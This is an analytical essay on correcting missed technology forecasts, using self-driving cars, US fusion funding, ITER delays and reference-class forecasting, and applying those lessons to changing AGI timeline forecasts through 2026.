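*Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015) was an early question on the platform Metaculus. In early 2016 the community gave a 35% chance that this would happen, and it did not. That is weak evidence against the community, because even someone who had been certain of the outcome would be favored over it by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 to 1. The 35% is still striking beside Christiano's bet from the same months, which allowed more than five additional years.

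Forecasting platforms can disagree on when a technology arrived, even when their questions have fixed terms. Good Judgment (2018) asked whether Waymo would launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018, and resolved the question as yes that March. Metaculus dates the commercial arrival of Level 4 to 20 October 2020. The questions are worded differently, so a forecaster who treated them as the same event could have been right on one platform and more than two years early on the other.

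Saved copies of two Metaculus questions show how the community's median forecasts moved. The first, Metaculus (2020), is about when self-driving taxis will be available to Metaculus users. It was still open in January 2025, so it evidently requires more than a public service in a few cities. The second, part of Metaculus' *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed*, is about Level 5, a car that can drive anywhere a person could.

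| Date of the copy | Median for the taxi question | Median for Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | 16 November 2026 | April 2030 |
| January 2025 | 23 December 2026 | 7 June 2030 |
| September 2025 | – | 4 August 2029 |

Over about three weeks the taxi median moved 37 days later, a slip rate of 1.7, but a few people changing their minds could cause that in a crowd of 140. Between January and September 2025, the Level 5 median moved ten months earlier in under eight months, a slip rate of −1.3. Forecasters may have been responding to Waymo adding cities and Tesla starting to carry passengers in Austin, but both services operated only in set areas, and Brooks noted in January 2026 that no company claimed to have Level 5. The community may have treated progress in easy places as progress towards driving everywhere.

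Metaculus did better on a narrower question, *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states* (2024), about where Waymo's driverless service would be open to the general public. In late 2024 the median was 4.1 states, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2.7 to 5.8. Waymo's five cities at the end of 2025 were in four states. The question had a countable answer and resolved only about a year later, both of which make forecasting much easier.

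In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, the programmer Jeff Atwood describes a $10,000 charity bet, still open, with fellow programmer John Carmack. Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. If the bet's terms are close enough to those of the Metaculus Level 5 series to compare, the Metaculus median slightly favoured Atwood in January 2025 and Carmack by September.

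The January 2025 forecast also gave a 25% chance of Level 5 by 9 October 2026. That date has passed, and robotaxis still operate only in set areas. If the forecast's probability is spread evenly between its published quartiles, ruling out arrival by that date moves the median from June 2030 to about the end of 2033 and lowers Carmack's chance of winning his bet from 47% to about 29%. Anyone who still gives him even odds needs other evidence since January 2025 that is about 2.4 times as likely if he wins as if he loses.

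## Finding why a date was missed and correcting the next one

Two projects that are each three years late may need different new dates. If a flood closed one site for three years, the remaining work may still take only as long as planned. If staff at the other site have taken twice as long as planned on every task, they will probably take twice as long on the rest too. A forecaster who doesn't know the cause can't tell whether to add a fixed number of years or to lengthen the estimate for all the remaining work.

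### Money that never came

Fusion researchers often blame missed dates on a lack of money. Their best evidence is the *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which then ran the US fusion programme. The plan described five funding paths, each with its own date for a demonstration reactor.

| Path | Pace of work | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
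|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Might never come | – |
| II | Moderate growth, with new projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III | "Aggressive" | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

Path II costs more than path III or IV because a slower programme has to pay its laboratories for more years. Even with path III's funding guaranteed, ERDA's forecast for tokamaks ranged from 1995 in the optimistic case to 2005 in the pessimistic case, so money was not the only uncertainty.

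The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* lists the actual budgets. Here they are, converted to millions of 1978 dollars with the list's price index, beside the plan.

| Fiscal year | Path II | Path III | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 332 |
| 1981 | 386 | 648 | 305 |
| 1985 | 415 | 686 | 279 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |
| 1995 | 600 | 1,041 | 166 |
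| 1998 | 683 | 654 | 105 |

From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.6 billion, or 30% of what path III required. The British physicist Steven Cowley told the New Yorker that this was close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there" (quoted in Steger 2021). His claim is slightly stronger than the one in the plan, which was that a reactor "might" never come on path I.

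The funding shortfall came late, and between 1978 and 1984 the programme still got about 89% of path II's money. Someone forecasting in those years therefore had some reason to expect a reactor early in the twenty-first century. Congress had also written the plan into law. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* reports that President Carter signed the act in October 1980, just as the energy crisis was ending, and that the government never carried it out.

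The lack of funding excuses ERDA's forecasts, which were conditional on it, but not those of anyone who told the public "fusion by 2000" without stating the condition. Anyone who left it out was also forecasting twenty years of budgets. ERDA's planners knew they couldn't control these, and wrote that funding was "finally decided by others". Conn (1999), in *Reflections on Fusion's History*, found that outside events, often global ones, had caused every major rise and fall in support for fusion, and that scientific success alone had never been enough. A forecaster in 1976 therefore had to consider how long the oil crisis would keep politicians interested.

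Suppose she thought path III's funding had a 20% chance of lasting two decades. She gave a reactor by 2000 a 50% chance if the funding lasted and a 2% chance if it didn't. Her overall forecast should then have been about 12%, and quoting only the 50% would have made a reactor seem about four times as likely.

The funding shortfall doesn't vindicate the plan either, because nobody found out whether path III would have worked. It required building several generations of large machines with little delay between them. ITER's start date has slipped by 18 years despite support from many governments. Her 50% should therefore depend on how funded projects have fared, because the lack of a reactor by 2000 is almost no evidence for or against it.

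For the next forecast, she could estimate how much the remaining work will cost and then assign probabilities to possible budgets. At the 1998 rate, spending the remaining $10.9 billion of path III would have taken about a century. This is only a rough guide, partly because it covers one country. ERDA put the US share of the world's fusion effort at about a third, so another country could have built a reactor while American budgets fell.

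### Faulty parts and unrealistic plans at ITER

ITER's delays had causes both inside and outside the project. In the talk *The ITER project progress*, ITER's chief scientist, Becoulet (2025), blamed the 2024 schedule change on late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans".

ITER's quality problems show how one fault can hold up a whole machine. Workers have to weld together the nine sectors of its vessel. They lowered the first complete module into the pit in May 2022, but the edges of the sectors were the wrong shape, and engineers decided that welding them there would be too difficult. Corrosion had also made pipes that cool the thermal shield crack and leak. By February 2025 workers had repaired two sectors and were repairing two more, a fifth was waiting, and suppliers were still making the other four.

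These causes call for different corrections. A pandemic closes a site temporarily. Faulty parts are likely to recur as long as workers are installing things that nobody has built before. If the planners were unrealistic about the work already done, they were probably unrealistic about the rest, unless they have since redone the whole plan.

Suppose a project had a ten-year plan and took eight years to finish the first five years' worth of work. A pandemic closed the site for one of those years, and faulty parts and tasks that ran long caused the other two years of delay. Excluding the closure, the work took seven years, or 1.4 times the plan. At that pace, the remaining five years' worth will also take seven. A manager who treats the whole delay as bad luck will forecast five years instead, while one who expects another year-long closure will forecast eight.

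Seven years may still be too few, because another unexpected event could close the site. Each such event is unlikely, but at least one is fairly likely over a long project, so the forecast should allow for them. Removing every past disruption from the record as exceptional would be a mistake.

A project can also reduce the chance that the cause of a delay recurs. ITER is building a facility to test some of its large magnets at operating temperature before installing them, and it has ordered new sections of thermal shield in case the repaired ones fail. These measures justify a somewhat earlier date than the past pace implies, but they help only with faults that someone has thought of.

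### Why the last failures take longest to remove

Driverless cars were late partly because their software has to handle rare situations. In its 2021 survey report, McKinsey expected these to be the hardest part of writing the software. More of them matter when cars drive at higher speeds, in cities or in bad weather.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a year, and its software has four faults that cause failures once every 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million miles. On average, the fleet will first encounter them after four days, five weeks, one year and ten years. If engineers fix each fault as soon as it appears, they will remove 90% of all failures in the first week. The last fault will still take ten years to appear, although anyone who extrapolates from the first week will expect a nearly perfect car within days. A fleet ten times as large would encounter the last fault after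 one year.

*Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) compares developing a self-driving car to crossing an American football field on which each ten-yard segment is twice as long as the one before. A player at the ninety-yard mark still has about half the distance to run. Nobody has measured whether the difficulty doubles, but the comparison shows how a project can be correctly described as "90% done" with half the work remaining.

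Confirming that the cars are safe takes longer again. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate is below a given benchmark. If *F* is the benchmark rate per mile and *C* the desired confidence, the distance is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*)

At 95% confidence, this is nearly 3/*F*. The times below are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock gave the figures for deaths, and the other two rows follow from their formula and the rates they reported for human drivers.

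| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | about 2 months |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |

Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as humans would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by driving that far without a death. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the fleet would have to reach about 435 million miles without another to pass. Estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for those 100 cars.

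*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which ranged from 5 to 30 billion miles, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. Driverless Future considers RAND's whole argument untenable as stated, and points out that it treats crashes as independent events with a constant rate. The rate does change, because engineers keep changing the software. But those changes can also make safety harder to demonstrate, because miles driven with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

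Carrying paying passengers has since made the miles much easier to collect. If Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides average five miles each, its cars cover 275 million miles in just over two years. But a service can collect those miles only after it launches, so a regulator has to let it open before there is much evidence from its record on deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need ways of showing safety besides test driving.

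If rare driving situations delayed a self-driving car, a forecaster setting a new date should count the tenfold reductions in failure rate still needed and check how long each of the last few took. If going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000 took a year, and the next tenfold reduction took two, then two more will probably take well over two years. The company may launch sooner by leaving out the hardest places, as robotaxi services have done, but that brings forward only the first launch.

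### When the main obstacle changes

In McKinsey's 2021 survey, 60% of executives named regulation as the greatest bottleneck. About 60% still did in 2023, while the average figure for technology had risen from 26% to 32%. Each survey had about 80 respondents, so that rise could easily be chance. In the third survey, high cost was clearly the biggest "pain point", and regulation and liability were in the middle.

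Regulation may have become less of a problem, but the question also changed in the last survey, from what was holding back adoption to problems in development. Executives also have a reason to name regulation, because it shifts the blame to someone else.

The rise in cost is better documented. Between 2021 and 2023, respondents raised their estimates of the investment needed before launch by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of vehicle. In the next survey, they raised their estimates for driverless trucks by another 50% to 60%, but only slightly for robotaxis. McKinsey suggests that companies already running robotaxis had learned what the service requires. If so, forecasts for trucks are likely to slip further than those for robotaxis.

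The white paper that Connected Automated Driving summarises attributes the slow rollout to technology, regulation and cost together. When several obstacles must be cleared, the last one cleared determines the date. Suppose a city will have its rules ready in 2028 and a robotaxi company will be able to cover its costs there in 2030. The service opens in 2030. If the city finishes its rules a year early, the date doesn't change. If costs fall enough by 2027 instead, the date moves up only to 2028, because the rules won't be ready sooner.

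Uncertainty about regulation also differs from uncertainty about cost. A regulator may approve a service in one vote, so the forecaster needs to estimate the probability of approval and, in case the vote fails, the date of the next one. Costs usually fall gradually, and they may level off while a human driver is still cheaper. A forecast that depends on cost therefore needs a higher probability that the service never arrives than one that depends on regulation.

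### Dates announced to win support

Some dates were too early because the people who announced them gained from an early date. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2022) separates two explanations for bad project forecasts, optimism bias, which is an honest mistake, and strategic misrepresentation, which is a deliberate attempt to get a project started. After long discussions with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he concluded that both were to blame.

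Optimism and lying can be hard to tell apart. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) discusses the "conspiracy of optimism", in which everyone involved goes along with a hopeful plan. It takes the strict view that people who decide to be optimistic are lying.

A forecaster can sometimes tell whether a project believed the date it missed by comparing its public date with its internal estimate. If the internal date was later, someone knew that the public date was wrong. If the two dates were the same, the staff probably believed the date and were mistaken. ITER seems to have had both problems, because its internal estimate in 2022 was later than its official date but still too early.

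An outsider who can't see a company's internal estimates can still ask how likely the company was to announce this date if it was going to be late. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 20% chance of opening a plant by 2030, and the company then announces 2030 as its date. She thinks 90% of companies that will open by then would announce that date. If only 15% of companies that will be late would also announce it, the announcement is six times as likely from a company that will succeed, and her estimate rises to 60%. But if the company is raising money, perhaps 60% of those that will be late would announce 2030 as well. The announcement is then only 1.5 times as likely from a company that will succeed, and her estimate rises from 20% to 27%.

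The announcement should count for more when the company would lose something by being late. A contract with large penalties for late delivery is better evidence than an interview, because fewer companies would sign one for a date they expected to miss. If the same executive has announced and missed many dates, his record can replace the guess of 60%.

### Forecasting from similar projects

People who plan a project usually think through its tasks and add up the time each will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view and named the resulting overoptimism the planning fallacy. The remedy is the outside view, which starts from how long similar projects took.

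*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells an example from Kahneman's own experience. His team was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who knew of similar teams how those teams had done. About 40% had given up. The others had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner picks a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The planner doesn't try to predict which specific problems will occur. British government guidance has used the procedure since the 2000s to set the percentages that planners must add to their cost estimates, according to *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018).

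The planner can keep the team's own estimate but move it towards the average for similar projects, and move it further if such estimates have been poor predictors. Suppose a team expects to take 6 years, similar projects averaged 12, and the correlation between past estimates and results is 0.3. Assuming the estimates and results were equally spread around that average, the new forecast is 12 + 0.3 × (6 − 12), or 10.2 years. She should also widen the forecast's range to match the spread among similar projects.

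*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) claims that the method has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting. But it also says that what was believed to be the method's first practical use in planning was still under development, so the claim can't have rested on a long record there. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) acknowledges that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that the hardest part is finding enough past projects with good data.

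That is a serious difficulty for fusion, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. A forecaster might use large physics machines, nuclear fission plants or first-of-a-kind chemical plants, and get different answers from each. She also has to include abandoned projects. If Kahneman's team had looked only at finished curricula, it would have missed the 40% chance of never finishing. Still, "our project is unique" is a poor reason to reject the method. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* cites research which found that managers' belief that their computing project was unique was among the best predictors of an unusually large overrun.

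Studies of technology forecasts are less discouraging than studies of large projects. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts. Only two, the forecasting method and the time horizon, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. When a forecast event did happen, it was about as likely to come before the predicted date as after it. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why.

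Carie Mullins, who co-wrote that paper, also did a related study for the US defence department. It found that extrapolating measured trends predicted dates more accurately than asking for opinions, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The two studies share an author and a subject, so they are not fully independent evidence.

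Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, likewise judged the accuracy of 1990s forecasts for 2020 to be "quite high". These forecasts described what would exist by a certain year, which is easier than predicting the year it will first appear.

A large sample of forecasts is less useful than it looks when the forecasts are vague. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) reviews a futurist team's assumptions about 2025. The team originally made 83 and called them all "highly probable". If that meant 90%, about eight should fail, and anything from three to fourteen failures would be unsurprising even if the assumptions were independent. But the team gave no number, so it could also have meant 75%, in which case about twenty failures would be expected.

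These results mean that "technology forecasts are always too early" is too simple a rule for correcting a date. The dates here that were most clearly too early came from people who were building the technology or raising money for it. For those dates, the track record of similar projects is the better guide.

### Counting the same delay twice

Suppose a company started work on a fusion plant in 2020 and planned to open it in 2030. Ten similar projects took on average 1.5 times as long as planned, so a forecaster predicted 2035. In 2026 the company announces that late magnets and other problems have put it two years behind, with four years of planned work done in six, and that it now expects to open in 2032. What should the forecaster predict now?

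| Method | Calculation | Opening date |
|---|---|---|
| The company's new plan | 2026 + 6 | 2032 |
| The factor applied to the original plan | 2020 + 1.5 × 10 | 2035 |
| The factor applied to the remaining work | 2026 + 1.5 × 6 | 2035 |
| The factor, plus the two-year delay | 2035 + 2 | 2037 |
| The factor applied to the revised plan | 2020 + 1.5 × 12 | 2038 |

She should still say 2035. The ten earlier projects were late because of problems with things like magnets, so the factor of 1.5 already includes such delays. The company took six years to do four years of work, exactly the pace she had expected. The last two rows include the same two-year delay a second time. The company makes the opposite mistake with its own date by assuming that the delays are over.

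She should change her date if the company is doing worse than the factor implies. If it had finished only three years' worth of work by 2026, seven years' worth would remain. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives 10.5 years, or the middle of 2036. She might choose an even later date, because a project that has taken twice as long as planned may be slower than most. She should also add time for a cause that the earlier projects never faced, such as a decision to double the size of the plant. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* sensibly requires anyone who departs from the outside view to have robust and clear evidence that the project's risks really are different.

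If 2035 passes without a plant, she will need the whole distribution instead of its average. Suppose the ten projects took 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.1 times their planned length. Relative to its plan, the new plant has now taken longer than six of them. The median of the remaining four is 1.9, which gives 2039. Multiplying the 15 years already spent by 1.5 would give mid-2042, which is later than the 2041 she would get from the slowest of the ten.

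## Which lessons apply to forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Forecast dates for fusion and driverless cars have mostly moved later, while dates for AGI have moved both ways, sometimes within a single year. A lesson from fusion or driverless cars therefore applies to AGI only if the reason behind it also applies.

### How dates for AGI have moved

Metaculus has two long-running questions on the subject. The community's median for "weakly general AI", a lower bar than AGI, was April 2027 in a copy from August 2025 and August 2028 in a copy from July 2026. It slipped 16 months in 11 months, a rate of about 1.5. A median can slip this fast without bad news, because a forecast with a long tail moves later by up to two years for every year without an arrival. The median for the "first general AI system" went from July 2032 to June 2033 and then back to October 2032. Only good news would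 explain that move to an earlier date. The median forecast among AI researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts also moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042.

The best-documented series of AGI forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median forecasts of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, up to January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* adds a revision from April 2026. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Where they gave only a year, the slip rates below are calculated from the middle of that year.

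| Forecaster | Period | Median at the start | Median at the end | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 to December 2022 | 2029 | 2027 | −1.5 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | 0 |
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 to January 2026 | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 |
| Kokotajlo | January to April 2026 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 | −6 |
| Lifland | 2021 to April 2025 | 2060 | 2031 | about −8 |
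| Lifland | April 2025 to January 2026 | 2031 | January 2035 | 4.7 |
| Lifland | January to April 2026 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 | −6 |

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, kept his median forecast for artificial general intelligence at 2027 for just over two years, so the time remaining fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. He then moved the date later, citing an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gaps that would remain after AI had mastered the benchmarks, and a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

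The events of 2025 seemed to support his view. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The time horizon did not reach eight hours by August 2025, although some people had seen good arguments that it might. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that it had doubled about every 135 days that year, against 210 days historically, which was faster growth but not a sudden jump.

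In early 2026 the horizon kept growing fast, and the AI Futures forecasters shortened their estimates of its doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought AI would need to complete three-year tasks reliably before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this requirement to one-year tasks. Lowering the requirement brings the forecast date forward without any change in the pace of progress, so readers should check the two reasons for a revision separately.

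The largest revision came in November, after METR reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a remark quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, so it moved about three years earlier in under three months. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

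Kokotajlo's median was 2027 in January 2025. He then moved away from that date, but in late November 2026 he again expected superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). A coherent forecaster can also change an estimate and later reverse the change, so the reversal is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of AGI before 2028 went from 50% to 25% and then to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.185, less than the total of 0.25 that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% should expect by the time the answer is known.

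### Changes in what the dates meant

Some newspapers overstated the 2025 slip. The year in the title *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, while Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. A forecast with a long tail of later dates usually has its mode well before its median. The Guardian and others compared the old mode with a new median, which raises the apparent slip rate between April 2025 and January 2026 from about 3.3 to 4.6. The authors admit that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. Even Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that it was debatable whether the scenario's dates should count as medians or modes.

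Until August 2026, the group had not settled whether its forecast dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) decided that their dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible. An unknown part of the change in dates since April may come from this decision. If a government halts the work in 2027, the November forecast will no longer apply and will not count as a miss, like the dates in the 1976 fusion plan when the funding did not come.

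### From a good demonstration to reliable use

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving research from 2017 to 2022, draws a lesson for AI from how long self-driving cars took to go from demonstration to product. In about 2014, a Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public about six years after that ride and reached ten metropolitan areas after about twelve years.

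In October 2025 Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had added two or three nines in five years. In his view, professional software also needs such high reliability, because one mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

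Christiano had answered much of this in July 2023, in his review of his lost bets. He wrote that driving depends on vigilance much more than most jobs do. Programmers write tests and think over their code, whereas drivers make a long series of snap judgements they can't check. But he accepted that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmark scores suggest, and that he had underestimated it.

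An AI system can be much more reliable if it can retry a problem and check its answers. Suppose it solves a problem half the time, each attempt is independent, and a quick test always recognises a correct answer. Ten attempts then raise its chance of success from 50% to 99.9%. A self-driving car can't try a junction ten times and keep the best result. An AI system that gives legal advice can produce ten answers, but this doesn't help if nobody can tell which one is right.

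AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take a person years or decades, and 90% of the time on those that would take hours or days.

That gap is much wider than a constant failure rate would produce. If a system were equally likely to fail in each hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about 6.6 times its 90% horizon, so a system that completed half of all two-year tasks would complete 90% of tasks lasting about 15 weeks. If the 90% figure is a few days, the system must fail some short tasks for reasons other than their length, much as a dark traffic light can stop a self-driving car that has driven thousands of miles without trouble.

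Evidence from inside AI companies further supports Karpathy's lesson. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI. It finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can handle only much shorter ones. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* implied. The comparison uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, so both findings may be right.

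The lesson from driving therefore applies only weakly to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but much more strongly to AGI defined as matching humans across most intellectual work, since much of that work is hard to test.

### Limited forms before general ones

Robotaxis arrived in limited areas, while a car that can drive anywhere still doesn't exist. AI has similarly become very strong at mathematics and programming but can't yet do a whole office job. Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models could not automate all white-collar work because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job, though he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

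Forecasts of AGI should also specify which capability they mean, because a single date for "AGI" would invite the same confusion as a single date for "self-driving". AI Futures gives separate dates for AI that replaces programmers, AI that replaces AI researchers and AI that outdoes experts at nearly everything. Claims of autonomy should also state how much human help remains, as Brooks has urged for robotaxis.

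Self-driving cars are a poor guide to how long general AI would take to follow limited AI. Running a robotaxi service in Phoenix does little to help build one in Boston, whereas AI that could do AI research might help build every later system, so it could bring general AI forward. Lifland and colleagues seem to expect this in their November update, since the probability they give to AI automating all white-collar work before 2028 is not much lower than the one they give to a superhuman AI researcher by then.

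Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the repaired version of Laplace's rule, is less sure. He puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. If it hasn't happened by the start of 2029, that outcome will have been at least 1.6 times as likely under Erdil's forecast as under Kokotajlo's. Someone who had trusted the two men equally would then raise their trust in Erdil from 50% to 62% or more.

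### How much more weight sceptics deserve

After losing his bets on robotaxis, Christiano decided to put more weight on "certain kinds of skeptical priors", meaning starting estimates that assume ambitious things will take a long time. He called this a small change, because he had given the outcome he bet on roughly even odds and his forecasts about AI had missed about equally often in each direction.

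In the same review, he gave roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. That was about the same as his hindsight figure for robotaxis, but he had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI and very few thinking about self-driving cars.

People working on self-driving cars had tended to think that 30% was too high, but the AGI researchers whom Christiano most respected thought that 30% by 2033 was too low. The advice to listen to developers and the advice to expect delays therefore agreed for cars but conflicted for AGI.

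AGI experts may be biased toward early dates, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field. Lifland allowed for this in 2021, when his median was about 2060. He moved it to 2050 a year later, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and by April 2025 it was 2031. The bias may well exist, but judged by his later views, his allowance for it was decades too large.

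Since 2025, many forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results, including his own forecasts as a member of a panel. He predicted faster progress than most on the first two benchmarks in this table.

| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
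| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though not yet formally validated |

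Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. The mathematical result is the most striking because the researchers' median forecast from December 2024 looks about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. According to *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had also proved the Riemann hypothesis by late November, in a form a computer can check.

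Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also expected benchmark scores to rise in equal steps. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that has risen slowly for a year can soon rise quickly.

Whether this should change an AGI forecast depends on what the forecaster thought benchmarks measured. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that a person can expect AGI to arrive late because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are only weakly linked to real work. High scores refute the first view but are almost no evidence against the second. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment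 by now. Epoch AI also found that forecasters had overestimated some measures for 2025, but advised against giving this much weight.

Someone who holds the second view can still say in advance what would change it. Erdil has done something close to this by predicting that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If it can do neither, AI will have progressed more slowly than Erdil, one of the more cautious forecasters, expected.

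Christiano's forecast has changed a lot since 2023. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that, unless development slows, he now sees about a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. At a constant hazard, his 2023 forecast implied only about a 3.5% chance of transformative AI in any given year. Raising 3.5% to 33% would take new evidence about 14 times as likely if the event is coming within the year as if it is not. That factor is only a rough guide to how much he changed his mind, because he probably did not have a constant hazard in mind, and superintelligence is a more demanding event than the one in his old forecast.

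### Dates from the companies that build AI

The heads of car companies named dates that were far too early, and AI companies have the same reasons to do so. Anthropic has predicted AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected this prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. It also said that nobody could tell what probability the company meant, since some of its statements sounded like more than 50% and others did not. As of late November 2026, the date had not yet passed.

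So far, however, AI companies' forecasts seem to need less adjustment than car companies' did. Todd found that company leaders were almost the only group to have been too optimistic over the past 18 months, and only slightly. Reading "in six months" as six to 18 months, or one to three times the stated wait, would have worked well. Sergey Brin forecast a self-driving car within five years, and it took about 1.6 times as long. Elon Musk promised "complete autonomy" within two years, and the wait, which isn't over, is already more than five times as long.

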